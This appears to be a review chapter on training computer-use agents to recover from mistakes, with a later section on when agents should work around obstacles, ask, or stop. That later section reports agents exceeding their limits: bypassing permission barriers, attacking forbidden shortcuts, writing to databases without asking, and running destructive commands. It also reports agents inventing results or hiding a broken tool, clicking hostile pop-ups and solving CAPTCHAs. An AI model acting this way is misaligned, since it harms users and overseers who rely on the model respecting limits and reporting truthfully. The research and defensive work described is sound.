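### What a repair example contains

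A repair example has the same parts as any other training example, but its history contains a mistake, and the target is a thought and action that help correct it. In one example from Bu and colleagues, an agent has to set the hue of a picture to 5.5 in the image editor GIMP. It has typed the number without selecting the old value, so the field now contains 55155.9. In the target thought, the agent explains that the new digits were added to the old ones. The target action is Ctrl+A, which selects the whole value so the agent can replace it. As with AgentNet, the mistake is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it.

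The methods of 2025 differed mainly in where the mistakes came from. *UI-TARS* (2025) was an early attempt to train an agent on its own. Wu and colleagues describe it as learning from live runs, with people annotating the feedback. Its 72-billion-parameter version completed 24.0% of OSWorld tasks within 15 steps, though this score doesn't show how much the corrections contributed. OpenCUA's developers used the slips that people made while recording AgentNet. Agent-R, a method for general language-model agents, collected recovery trajectories in advance and trained on them by imitation, according to Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*

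Wu and colleagues' own method, GUI-Reflection, adds other training to the edited recordings described earlier. Before the model works on full tasks, it practises choosing the action that would undo a given step, and trying again after being told that it clicked in the wrong place. Later, it attempts tasks from 215 templates in 11 Android apps. The software keeps the good steps from successful runs and the correct steps before the mistake from failed ones. For each failed run, it also adds two new examples, one showing what the agent should have done instead and one showing how it should react now that the mistake has happened. The model trains on these steps and examples, then attempts more tasks. This process is close to DAgger, with a language model in place of the human expert.

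### Growing a tree of attempts

RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis), the method of Bu and colleagues, searches for mistakes more systematically. It arranges all attempts at a task in a tree, in which attempts that begin with the same actions share a trunk. Software can return to any state in the tree by action replay and start a new branch there. It works as follows:

1. An agent attempts the task four times, and a judging model marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
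2. On the successful attempts, software picks a state in which the agent could easily have gone wrong. It returns to that state and lets the agent continue. Some of the new branches fail and reveal mistakes that the first four attempts didn't contain.
3. On the failed attempts, a model called the reflector looks for the faulty step and writes advice on how to repair it. It also reads notes on neighbouring branches, which may show what would have worked.
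4. Software returns to the faulty state, and another model continues from there with the advice.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 32 rounds, which gives 4 + 2 × 32 = 68 attempts per task.

In one tree, an agent had finished a task involving language settings but then removed English from the list of languages. The reflector advised restoring English because removing it wasn't part of the task. With this advice, the model put English back and completed the task.

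To choose a state on a successful path, the software gives each one a fragility score:

f = (1 − r) + c × √(ln(Vₚ + 1) / (V + 1))

To estimate r, the agent proposes several actions in that state, a critic judges each one, and r is the share judged correct. V is the number of times the software has branched from the state, Vₚ is the same count for the state before it, and c is 0.25. The first term favours states where the agent often errs, and the second favours states the software has rarely branched from.

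Suppose an agent is making a chart and exporting it, and proposes four actions in each state.

| State | Proposals judged correct | Vₚ | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data range | 1 of 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 + 0.09 = 0.84 |
| Naming the file | 2 of 4 | 9 | 0 | 0.50 + 0.38 = 0.88 |
| Opening the export menu | 4 of 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 + 0.26 = 0.26 |

The software branches from the file-naming state because it has already explored the data-range state four times, even though the agent is more likely to choose the wrong data range. With c this small, such a switch is uncommon. If Vₚ were 3 for both states, the data-range state would keep the higher score until the software had branched from it 44 times, more than the 32 rounds allow. Most of the variety therefore has to come from new states that the branches add. For failed paths, the formula uses a priority between 0 and 1, which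 the reflector assigns, in place of 1 − r.

The training data consists of single steps from these attempts. Critics remove wrong steps and keep good ones, even from attempts that failed. A step counts as a reflection only if its thought states that earlier work was wrong and proposes a correction. From 20,000 tasks and three agents, the researchers obtained about 1.5 million ordinary steps and 700,000 reflections. They used 720,000 ordinary steps and 80,000 reflections to train the final models, RoTS-7B and RoTS-32B. Producing the data cost about $48,100 and took 16 days.

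### What the reflections contributed

RoTS-32B completed 33.2% of GUI-RobustEval cases at error depth 5, with an awareness rate of 58.8%. Its teacher, Qwen3-VL-Plus, which had served as both the reflector and the model that carried out the advice, completed 33.5%, with an awareness rate of 65.4%. On OSWorld, in runs of up to 50 steps, RoTS-32B scored 47.4% and Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 35.2%.

Bu and colleagues also argue that RoTS makes agents more consistent. RoTS-32B's All-Pass@4, the share of tasks completed in all four runs, was 33.8%, or 29% below its average success rate. OpenCUA-32B's was 55% below its average. But the All-Pass@4 of RoTS-32B's teacher, Qwen3-VL-Plus, was only 30% below its average (24.5% versus 35.2%), so RoTS-32B may have inherited its teacher's consistency.

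Smaller experiments separate the effects better. Each used 100,000 steps to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Where the data included reflections, they made up 10% of it.

| Training data | Error awareness | Success after an error | OSWorld success | OSWorld All-Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, no reflections | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Human demonstrations, reflections on human errors | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
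| Human demonstrations, reflections on agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| Agents' steps, reflections on agents' errors | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Replacing reflections on human errors with reflections on agents' errors raised OSWorld success from 16.1% to 18.8%, or about ten more tasks out of 369. The effect on recovery was much larger, which Bu and colleagues attribute to a better match with the mistakes agents make. That is probably right, but the two sets of reflections also came from different pipelines, and the RoTS critics may have selected better ones. Having the same model write and filter both sets would separate the effect of the errors' source from the effect of the reflections' quality.

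Both kinds of branching raised OSWorld success. It was 18.1% when a similar budget was spent entirely on independent attempts, 19.6% with only branches from fragile states added, 19.5% with only advised repairs added, and 21.4% with both. Advised repairs alone raised awareness from 19.9% to 28.3%, while branches from fragile states alone raised it to 22.5%.

The researchers also tested different limits on how many steps a repair in the training data could take. Without reflections, the model completed 12.1% of tasks after an error. With repairs of up to two steps it completed 15.5%, with up to five steps 20.7%, and with no limit 22.1%. Long repairs seem to add little, but the test cases begin at most five steps after the mistake, so the model had few chances to use what it learned from them.

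A 10% share of reflections worked best. With a 30% share, OSWorld success fell to 14.8%, below the 18.5% reached without any reflections. Even the final RoTS model sometimes overcorrects. During a search for discounted large shirts, a page didn't load completely. The agent took it for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from there.

### Repairing errors in long workflows

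RoTS works on fairly short tasks, and its judge reads only a description of the attempt. Hu and colleagues built CUA-Recovery-Train with a method called ReRail, which works on their long combined tasks. For these tasks, a program has already recorded every correct intermediate value.

A language model first turns each MyPCBench task into a graph of operations, such as reading a record, adding up amounts or sending a message. The software runs each graph to check that it works, and 135 of the 184 tasks passed. The software then joins tasks by replacing a value in one instruction with the result of another task. For example, if one task looks up the date of a flight and another reserves a table on a given date, the combined instruction can leave out the date. The agent has to find the date itself, and if it gets it wrong, it will book the wrong day.

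The software also tests its own checks by deliberately changing intermediate values. It keeps a workflow only if the checks catch at least half of these changes. In one round of construction, the checks missed 5,929 of 17,857 changes across all candidate workflows, including those the software later rejected. A repair could therefore pass the checks and still leave something wrong.

The final set has 477 workflows, of which 377 are for training. The six agents from the test attempt them, and the software cuts each failed run at the same error depths as in the test. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model that the researchers want to train, then tries to finish the task from each point. Because it rarely recovers unaided, it receives hints of increasing detail:

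1. The first hint identifies the wrong step. In the run where an agent ordered nine trophies instead of ten, it would point to the step where the agent counted the award categories.
2. If eight attempts fail, the next hint adds the evidence that contradicts the step, such as the document listing ten categories.
3. If eight more attempts fail, the hint also identifies the affected data, such as the quantity in the order.
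4. If another eight fail, a teacher model gets one attempt with the most detailed hint.

The first continuation to pass the final check becomes a training example. The researchers list about 3,350 attempts by the teacher, so up to 39% of the 8,577 examples could have come from it.

Before training, the software removes the hint and checks the continuation for information that could only have come from the hint. Training uses the ordinary imitation loss, with the whole successful continuation as the target. The model has to produce the repair without a warning, as it would in real use.

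Removing the hint creates a problem that the check may not fully solve. A model that is told where the mistake is can write a continuation that starts by questioning the mistaken step, even if nothing in the history gives a reason to question it. Training on such an example may teach the agent to question steps without looking for evidence.

### How much training on repairs helped

Hu and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on successful runs of the same workflows, with the same amount of text, to separate the effect of repairs from familiarity with the applications. The first three columns show averages over six error depths, measured on the original model's failures. The last two show results from a clean start on MyPCBench and on Odysseys, a set of 200 tasks on live websites.

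| Training data | Error awareness | Partial score | Pass@3 after an error | MyPCBench Pass@3 | Odysseys Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Repairs | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on repairs produced much larger gains than training on successes. On MyPCBench, the source of the training tasks, successful runs added 4.6 points and repairs added 15.3. The improvement on Odysseys was smaller, but it is stronger evidence of general ability because the training data didn't include its websites.

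The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Successful runs presumably come more often from easy workflows, while repairs come from workflows that at least one agent failed. The teacher also produced some of the repairs. Part of the repairs' advantage may therefore come from demonstrating difficult workflows, whether or not the demonstrations begin with a mistake. This would help explain why the trained model improved so much from a clean start but still hardly ever completed a task after an inherited error.

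Complete repairs remained rare, especially late ones. When the trained model took over the original model's failures at depth 0, it completed 4.7% of the tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. At depth 15 it completed 1.8% and the original model completed none. Neither model completed any at depths 20 and 25. Even at depth 25, though, the trained model noticed more errors (awareness rose from 15.6% to 29.0%) and did more of the work correctly (the partial score rose from 3.9% to 14.3%).

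The skill carried over to other agents' mistakes when the takeover came early. At depth 0, the trained model completed 16.6% of the tasks that Kimi-K3 had failed, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. At depth 20, Kimi-K3 did better, completing 23.1% compared with the trained model's 15.2%.

### Why more reflection data harmed one model but not the other

Reflections made the RoTS model worse when they were 30% of its training data, but Hu and colleagues' model improved when trained only on repairs. The 30% and 100% figures aren't comparable because the two groups counted different things.

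Each RoTS example is a single step in which the agent reports that earlier work was wrong. When these examples make up 30% of the training mixture, an agent that learns to report mistakes that frequently will often abandon good work. Each ReRail example is an entire continuation, most of which is probably ordinary work. If the agent takes four steps to notice and correct a mistake, then 36 more to finish the task, a dataset made only of such examples would contain 10% repair steps, the same as the best RoTS mixture. Hu and colleagues don't report the actual share of repair steps.

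The models also started with different levels of skill. Bu and colleagues kept the total at 100,000 steps, so raising the share of reflections from 10% to 30% removed 20,000 ordinary steps. Their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could hardly operate a computer before training and probably needed those steps more than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would have.

ReRail's data could still train an agent to report errors that aren't there, because every history in it contains a mistake. The awareness tests wouldn't detect this, since all their cases also contain an error, except perhaps depth 0 in GUI-RobustEval. An agent that always reported a problem would score close to 100%. The better results from a clean start suggest that false alarms didn't do much harm, but nobody has measured how often the trained model raises them on correct histories. Researchers could test this by giving the model correct histories,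 and could then vary the share of such histories in the training data.

### Learning from rewards

Imitation requires a person or model to produce the repair first. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task itself, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that live practice lets agents learn to leave wrong states and adapt to pop-ups and slow pages.

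*ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applied this to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, using 256 virtual computers at once. The model attempted each task eight times, and training compared the attempts and reused stored successes, as with AgentHijack-Agent. This raised the model's OSWorld score from 23.5% to 29.9%. Training without the stored successes raised it only to 26.0%. But the model was trained on 128 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and Lu and colleagues found little improvement on tasks it had not been trained on.

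They chose those 128 tasks because the model had solved each of them at least once in 16 attempts. Comparing attempts is useful only when some succeed and others fail. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, give the chance that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With eight attempts, this is about 99% for a task the agent completes half the time, 34% for one it completes 5% of the time, and 8% for one it completes 1% of the time.

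Repairs are also rare in training runs. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in one run out of ten and repairs it one time in twenty. Only one run in 200 contains the repair, so about 96% of groups of eight attempts contain no example of it. Even when a repair occurs, the reward applies to the whole run, so training makes the mistake more likely along with its correction. In a failed run, training discourages every step, including one where the agent correctly noticed a problem. Over enough runs, training should favor useful steps because they appear more often in successful runs, but each run on a real desktop is slow.

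Later work aims to get more information from each run. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) gives rewards along the trajectory as well as at the end. It relies on recorded data and known correct answers, so it can't teach a response to a situation that nobody recorded. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge tasks that have no official check, and corrects for the judge's expected mistakes during training. This correction matters for recovery because a judge that accepts unfinished work rewards the agent for overlooking its own errors. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes training on about 1,500 desktop and 500 web tasks, starting from models already fine-tuned on long demonstrations. Starting with a model that can complete some tasks gives this kind of training more successes to learn from.

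### Practising with interruptions

Developers can give agents more practice at recovery by deliberately causing problems during training. Gan and colleagues built AnTrap, a set of 236 Android tasks with ten kinds of disturbance. Some disturbances, such as pop-ups, come from outside the agent, while others imitate its mistakes, for instance by moving its click to the wrong place. The researchers trained GUI-Owl-7B with reinforcement learning on undisturbed tasks, then trained ten more copies, each with one kind of disturbance. The table gives Pass@3 for some of the results.

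| Test condition | Before training | Trained without disturbances | Trained with the same disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% (average of ten copies) |
| Pop-ups, alerts and app jumps | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Misplaced click | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% |
| False or outdated observation | 40.7% | 41.9% | 45.8% |
| Frozen screen | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| Sudden switch to another app | 26.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% |
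| Forced loop | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |

Practice on undisturbed tasks made the agent better at ordinary work but hardly helped with pop-ups and alerts. The gap between its undisturbed score and its score under these interruptions grew from 19.9 to 24.6 points. Practice with interruptions reduced the gap to 15.3 points. UI-TARS-1.5-7B showed a similar pattern. Its score under interruptions rose from 28.0% to 29.2% after practice without interruptions, and to 36.4% after practice with them. These gains are for the kind of disturbance each copy had practised, so they don't show that an agent trained on pop-ups could handle a frozen screen.

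Gan and colleagues conclude that loops and frozen screens expose limits that this kind of training alone can't remove. Their results support this for the two small models they trained, but not all agents have these limits. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think, a newer model of similar size, scored 66.1% without disturbances and 65.3% when forced into loops. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did much better on undisturbed tasks, fell from 74.2% to 61.9%. Resistance to loops evidently depends on something other than general ability, and better training may be able to provide it.

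Zhou and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a desktop experiment. They interrupted 300 OSWorld tasks with events such as notifications, update dialogs and another user opening programs. They used 129 types of interruption in training and 24 others in testing. The table shows the share of tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed at least once in eight attempts after each kind of training.

| Training | Undisturbed | With one new interruption |
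|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ARPO without interruptions | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO with interruptions | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| ENVS without interruptions | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS with interruptions | 29.0% | 29.0% |

ARPO did slightly worse on interrupted tasks after training with interruptions than after training without them. The difference is only six tasks out of 300 and could be chance, but it isn't the clear gain that Gan and colleagues found on phones. The desktop test was harder and more realistic because it used interruptions that the agent hadn't trained on. The training may also have been too disruptive. Runs ended after 15 steps, and tasks that the model completed at least half the time received three to five interruptions each, which probably left fewer successes to learn from.

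ENVS, Zhou and colleagues' method, separates the search for successful runs from the training. When the model proposes clearly different actions, the software starts additional virtual computers to try them. It keeps only the runs that pass OSWorld's check, and the model learns to imitate them. Difficult tasks get extra weight so that easy ones don't dominate. ENVS gave the best results in both conditions. With interruptions, it took 153 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for ARPO.

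Most of the improvement came on tasks used in training. In the test with interruptions, success rose from 66.3% to 88.4% on the 86 training tasks, but only from 1.9% to 5.1% on the other 214. Collecting the runs with interruptions made little difference to how well the agent handled new interruptions. The two success rates, 29.0% and 28.3%, differ by two tasks.

The interruptions had a clearer effect on a separate test of whether the model refuses to click when the requested element isn't on the screen. The original model scored 14.8%. It scored 1.9% after ENVS training on undisturbed runs and 16.7% after training on interrupted runs. A model trained only on tasks where everything works may learn that there is always something to click.

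## When an agent should work around an obstacle, ask or stop

Some obstacles are faults and others are limits. A frozen page is a fault, and the agent can reload it or find another way to get the same result. A limit exists because somebody decided that certain people or programs shouldn't go further, at least not without permission. Denied permissions, security warnings, password requests and CAPTCHAs are usually limits. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to keep automated programs out, so an agent that solves one defeats its purpose.

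The right response depends on who can remove the obstacle.

| Obstacle | Who can remove it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen page | the agent | wait, reload the page or restart the program |
| Expired login | the user | ask the user to sign in |
| CAPTCHA | the user | hand over the screen, then continue |
| Folder the user has no right to open | the folder's owner | stop and tell the user whose permission is missing |
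| Warning that a website may be fake | nobody, if the warning is right | leave the page and report the warning |

The message on the screen often doesn't show which kind of obstacle the agent has hit. "Access denied" can appear because a login expired, because the server is set up wrongly, or because the user isn't allowed to see the file. In all three cases, trying to open the file again is harmless, but signing in with a colleague's password is wrong. An agent can therefore check for a fault without bypassing a limit, as long as it uses only the access the user gave it.

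Whether a workaround is acceptable depends on the obstacle. When GPT-5.5 bypassed the drifting pop-up on the hotel site by sending the booking request directly, it only avoided a nuisance. If the site had required a person to confirm the price, the same request would have bypassed that restriction.

### Why rewards for completion hide the difference

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and is denied permission each time. In one attempt, it finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to complete the task. In the other three, it stops and reports the problem. If only completion earns a reward, training that compares the attempts, as with AgentHijack-Agent, makes using the password more likely and reporting the problem less likely. It would favour an acceptable workaround, such as reloading a frozen page, in the same way.

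Developers can correct this by penalising unauthorised actions, as OpenAI reports doing in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But training also needs tasks where stopping is the right answer, and a judge that can recognise them. Dataset builders lose some of these tasks when they filter out impossible ones. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in its models' coding work to eagerness to finish, combined with the assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

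### Pursuing a goal regardless of context

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) defines "blind goal-directedness" as the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe or possible. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, contains 90 desktop tasks built on OSWorld, with 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior.

The first is a lack of attention to context. For example, a user asks an agent to share an agenda with colleagues, and the agent sends the whole document, including the user's private notes. The second is guessing when an instruction is ambiguous. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a directory. The directory contains two scripts, and agents often choose one by its name and run it without reading it, which deletes all the files.

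The third pattern is pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal. In one task, agents are told to create a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space used as extra memory) on a 54 GB disk. After failing in the graphical program, agents treated the disk's size as a fault to work around and tried powerful disk commands in the terminal, which sometimes left the computer unable to start.

Shayegani and colleagues used a language model, o4-mini, to judge from each run whether the agent set out to do the undesired thing and whether it succeeded. They also tested two additions to the agents' instructions. In the first, they told the agent to consider safety, privacy and feasibility. In the second, they also told it to pause and reflect before each step. The table compares the standard instructions with the reflective ones.

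| Model | Set out to do it, standard | Set out to do it, reflective | Carried it out, standard | Carried it out, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 77.7% | 17.7% | 12.1% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 68.9% | 57.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 61.1% | 45.5% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 44.4% | 54.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4% | 88.8% | 21.1% | 16.6% |
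| Computer-Use-Preview (OpenAI) | 73.3% | 63.3% | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 45.6% | 35.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| Average | 80.8% | 61.4% | 41.3% | 27.3% |

Without the pause, the instruction to consider safety and feasibility lowered the average from 80.8% to 65.2%. The two small models did relatively little damage, mainly because they failed to carry out what they attempted.

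As with inherited errors, agents often noticed a problem and continued anyway. In one run, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the user's files was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the huge partition was unrealistic but tried to create it because the user had asked for it.

The researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably provoked the behaviour, so the 80.8% doesn't estimate how often agents behave this way in normal work. The judge also seems slightly too strict. In a comparison with human labels on 48 runs by GPT-4.1, it found every case that people found, but about 9% of the cases it reported were wrong. If that error rate holds for the other models, the true average is closer to 73%.

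It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement from prompting comes from good judgment, because every task contains a trap and an agent that refused all 90 would get a perfect score. A fair test of the reflective instructions would include similar tasks without a trap and count how many of those the agent needlessly abandons.

### Dialogs from someone other than the user

A screenshot doesn't show who created a dialog. A request to install an update may come from the operating system, or it may be a picture an advertiser made to look like one. The agent's model reads the text in the picture along with the user's instruction, and has to work out which came from the user. An agent that has learned to answer every dialog and get back to work is therefore easy to misdirect.

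*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) added hostile pop-ups to 50 easy OSWorld tasks and 72 easy VisualWebArena tasks. The agents used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which it appeared, and their success rate fell by 47%, from about 35% of tasks to 18%. Clicking the pop-up only wasted time in this test, but on a real computer it could install malicious software.

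The agents responded to the text of the pop-ups, since they clicked blank ones in fewer than 4% of steps. In the main experiment, the text referred to the user's task, which an advertiser usually wouldn't know. When the researchers had a model guess the task from the screen instead, the click rate ranged from 8% to 54%, depending on the model and setup. The 86% is therefore closer to a worst case than to the rate to expect on an ordinary website.

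Simple defences didn't help much. Agents still clicked pop-ups labelled as advertisements more than half the time. Telling agents to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect, and a more specific instruction reduced clicks by about a quarter. Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but even a low click rate per step adds up over a task, and GPT-4 Turbo still clicked at least one pop-up in 32% of OSWorld tasks.

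*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 492 risky tasks. In 254 of the tasks, the danger comes from something on the computer or website. The table shows average results for four kinds of danger.

| Danger | Agent intended the risky action | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups and advertisements | 90.3% | 57.2% |
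| Misleading text on the screen | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| Fake login forms | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| CAPTCHAs | 74.6% | 37.5% |

As with BLIND-ACT, task selection raises these rates, because the researchers mostly kept tasks that often led to risky behaviour. The reasons for the failures are more informative than the rates. Agents frequently tried to close a pop-up, missed the small "X" and hit the advertisement, which better grounding would prevent. With CAPTCHAs, agents typically reasoned that they had to pass the check to complete the user's instruction. Better grounding would worsen the results here, because agents would get through more of the checks.

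### Current defences

One defence is a separate check of each action before it runs. In the first, quick check described in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a model judges whether the proposed action clearly serves the user's original objective. The model is also warned not to trust instructions in the screenshot. A model may judge this more reliably than whether the action will work, because the question is narrower. But a real permission dialog can also look unrelated to the user's objective, so a check that is too strict will block the detours agents need to take after ordinary interruptions.

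Developers can also train the model to resist hostile instructions, which OpenAI generates with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's internal tests of instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts allowed per scenario, it estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for repeated attempts matters more because an attacker can place the same content on many pages.

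Anthropic reports less change in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 86% from 2024 because the attacks and scoring differ. They suggest that the strongest models now resist most but not all hostile instructions.

### Workarounds and invented results

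Even without hostile text, an agent may overstep limits simply because it is looking for another way to finish its task. OpenAI tests this by starting a run just after the agent has met a barrier in an office task, such as an access error or a content restriction. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards that its products use. Still, 19% is high for a model that OpenAI describes as its most aligned.

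GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both tried to get around barriers much less often when explicitly told not to. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, a second model called Auto-review can block risky commands, and its denial message includes an instruction not to attempt anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such a denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. The tests differ in other ways, but the clear wording probably helped.

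In an experiment that supports this, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against systems outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might act differently on a real network. Even so, a user who wants an agent to stay within certain limits should state them.

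Agents may be more likely to take forbidden shortcuts when tasks are harder. OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult security problems and planted a forbidden shortcut outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gives 48% for what appears to be the same test.

Such behaviour is much rarer in ordinary work. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have continued 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or about one in 1,600. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged 73. In one of Astra's cases, the user wanted test accounts added to a workspace. The normal method rejected the request, so Astra tried, without asking, to write the accounts directly into the database through an administrative connection. In another, it changed a rule that prevented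 the release of unreviewed code. In its reasoning, Astra mentioned more often than Sol did that it might be in a test (9.6% against 2.8%). But when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Agents can also hide an obstacle by inventing the result. In one OpenAI test, the task required a web search but the search tool didn't work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Users can deal with a failed search if the agent reports it, but they may act on an invented answer without knowing anything went wrong.

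Agents would be less useful if they could never take steps the user hadn't planned. Simon Willison, a programmer, describes leaving Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to investigate a problem with a dialog. He returned to find it opening browser windows and navigating to the dialog, although he hadn't told it to use browser automation and had thought it couldn't. No one had forbidden this, and it helped with the task. But a user might reasonably want to know in advance that an agent can take over their browser.

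### A rule for asking

When an agent is unsure what the user wants, it can compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of a question. It should ask when

p × C > c

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, C is the cost if it is, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time and that time is worth $30 an hour, so c is $1.

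| | Filing an invoice | Paying a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What is unclear | which of two folders to use | which of two companies with similar names to pay |
| Chance of being wrong (p) | 20% | 2% |
| Cost of being wrong (C) | $0.50, for a minute spent moving the file | $2,000, if the money can't be recovered |
| Expected cost of acting (p × C) | $0.10 | $40 |
| Cost of asking (c) | $1 | $1 |
| Decision | choose a folder and mention it at the end | ask |

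The agent should ask about the payment even though it is far more confident about it. It should ask unless the chance of a mistake is below 0.05% ($1 / $2,000). Agents can't estimate their chance of error that precisely. The agent that counted nine award categories instead of ten had no reason to think it was probably wrong. For payments, deletions and messages, always requiring the agent to ask is therefore safer than relying on its confidence.

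The agent should file the invoice without asking, even if it were certain to choose the wrong folder, because a question is more trouble than moving the file. But this assumes that someone notices the mistake. If the misplaced invoice leads to a $40 late fee, the expected cost of acting is $8 and the agent should ask. Mentioning the choice in the final report is an easy way to help the user notice a mistake while it can still be undone.

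The rule also assumes that the user catches the mistake when asked. If the user catches only a share q of wrong actions, asking is worthwhile when

q × p × C > c

A user who reads each request carefully may catch nearly all the errors, but one who has already approved thirty harmless requests that day may press "Approve" without reading the next. If q falls to 5%, asking about the $2,000 payment saves only $2 on average. A needless question therefore takes two minutes and also makes the user's later approvals less reliable. For this reason, asking about every advertisement, as the reference answers in GUI-Robust require, would be a mistake.

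Users are less likely to approve an action carelessly if the agent's question shows what might be wrong. For example, an agent could ask "Pay $2,000 to Northfield Ltd, not Northfield Services?" instead of "Continue?", which gives the user nothing to check.

The calculation is for cases where the agent is unsure what the user wants, and an agent shouldn't use it to decide whether to get around a limit. If an agent reads a file it isn't allowed to open, any harm falls on the file's owner, and the agent can't ask the owner or judge how serious that harm would be. The user's approval would make this acceptable only if the user had the authority to give it.

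### How often users want questions

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people compare two anonymous agents on a task they choose. Both agents carry out the same instruction on identical computers, and the person votes for the better one. The agents can pause to ask the user questions. In 2,201 votes on 12 models, agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many.

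Part of the reason is that real instructions averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as which file to use. Many agents guessed and based their later steps on the guess. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Operator were better at asking for the missing details.

The result doesn't prove that one or two questions are ideal. Correctness influenced the votes most, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator were also among the four highest-ranked agents, so some of the votes may have been for their general ability. The voters had come to watch the agents work, so a question hardly interrupted them. Someone who hands over a task to attend a meeting would probably tolerate fewer questions. When both agents succeeded, voters didn't consistently prefer the faster one, perhaps also because they had set aside the time.

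### Confirmation and handover in current products

OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to pause for approval, such as before purchases and certain messages. The company tested it in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The table shows how often the agents caused unintended outcomes.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
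|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

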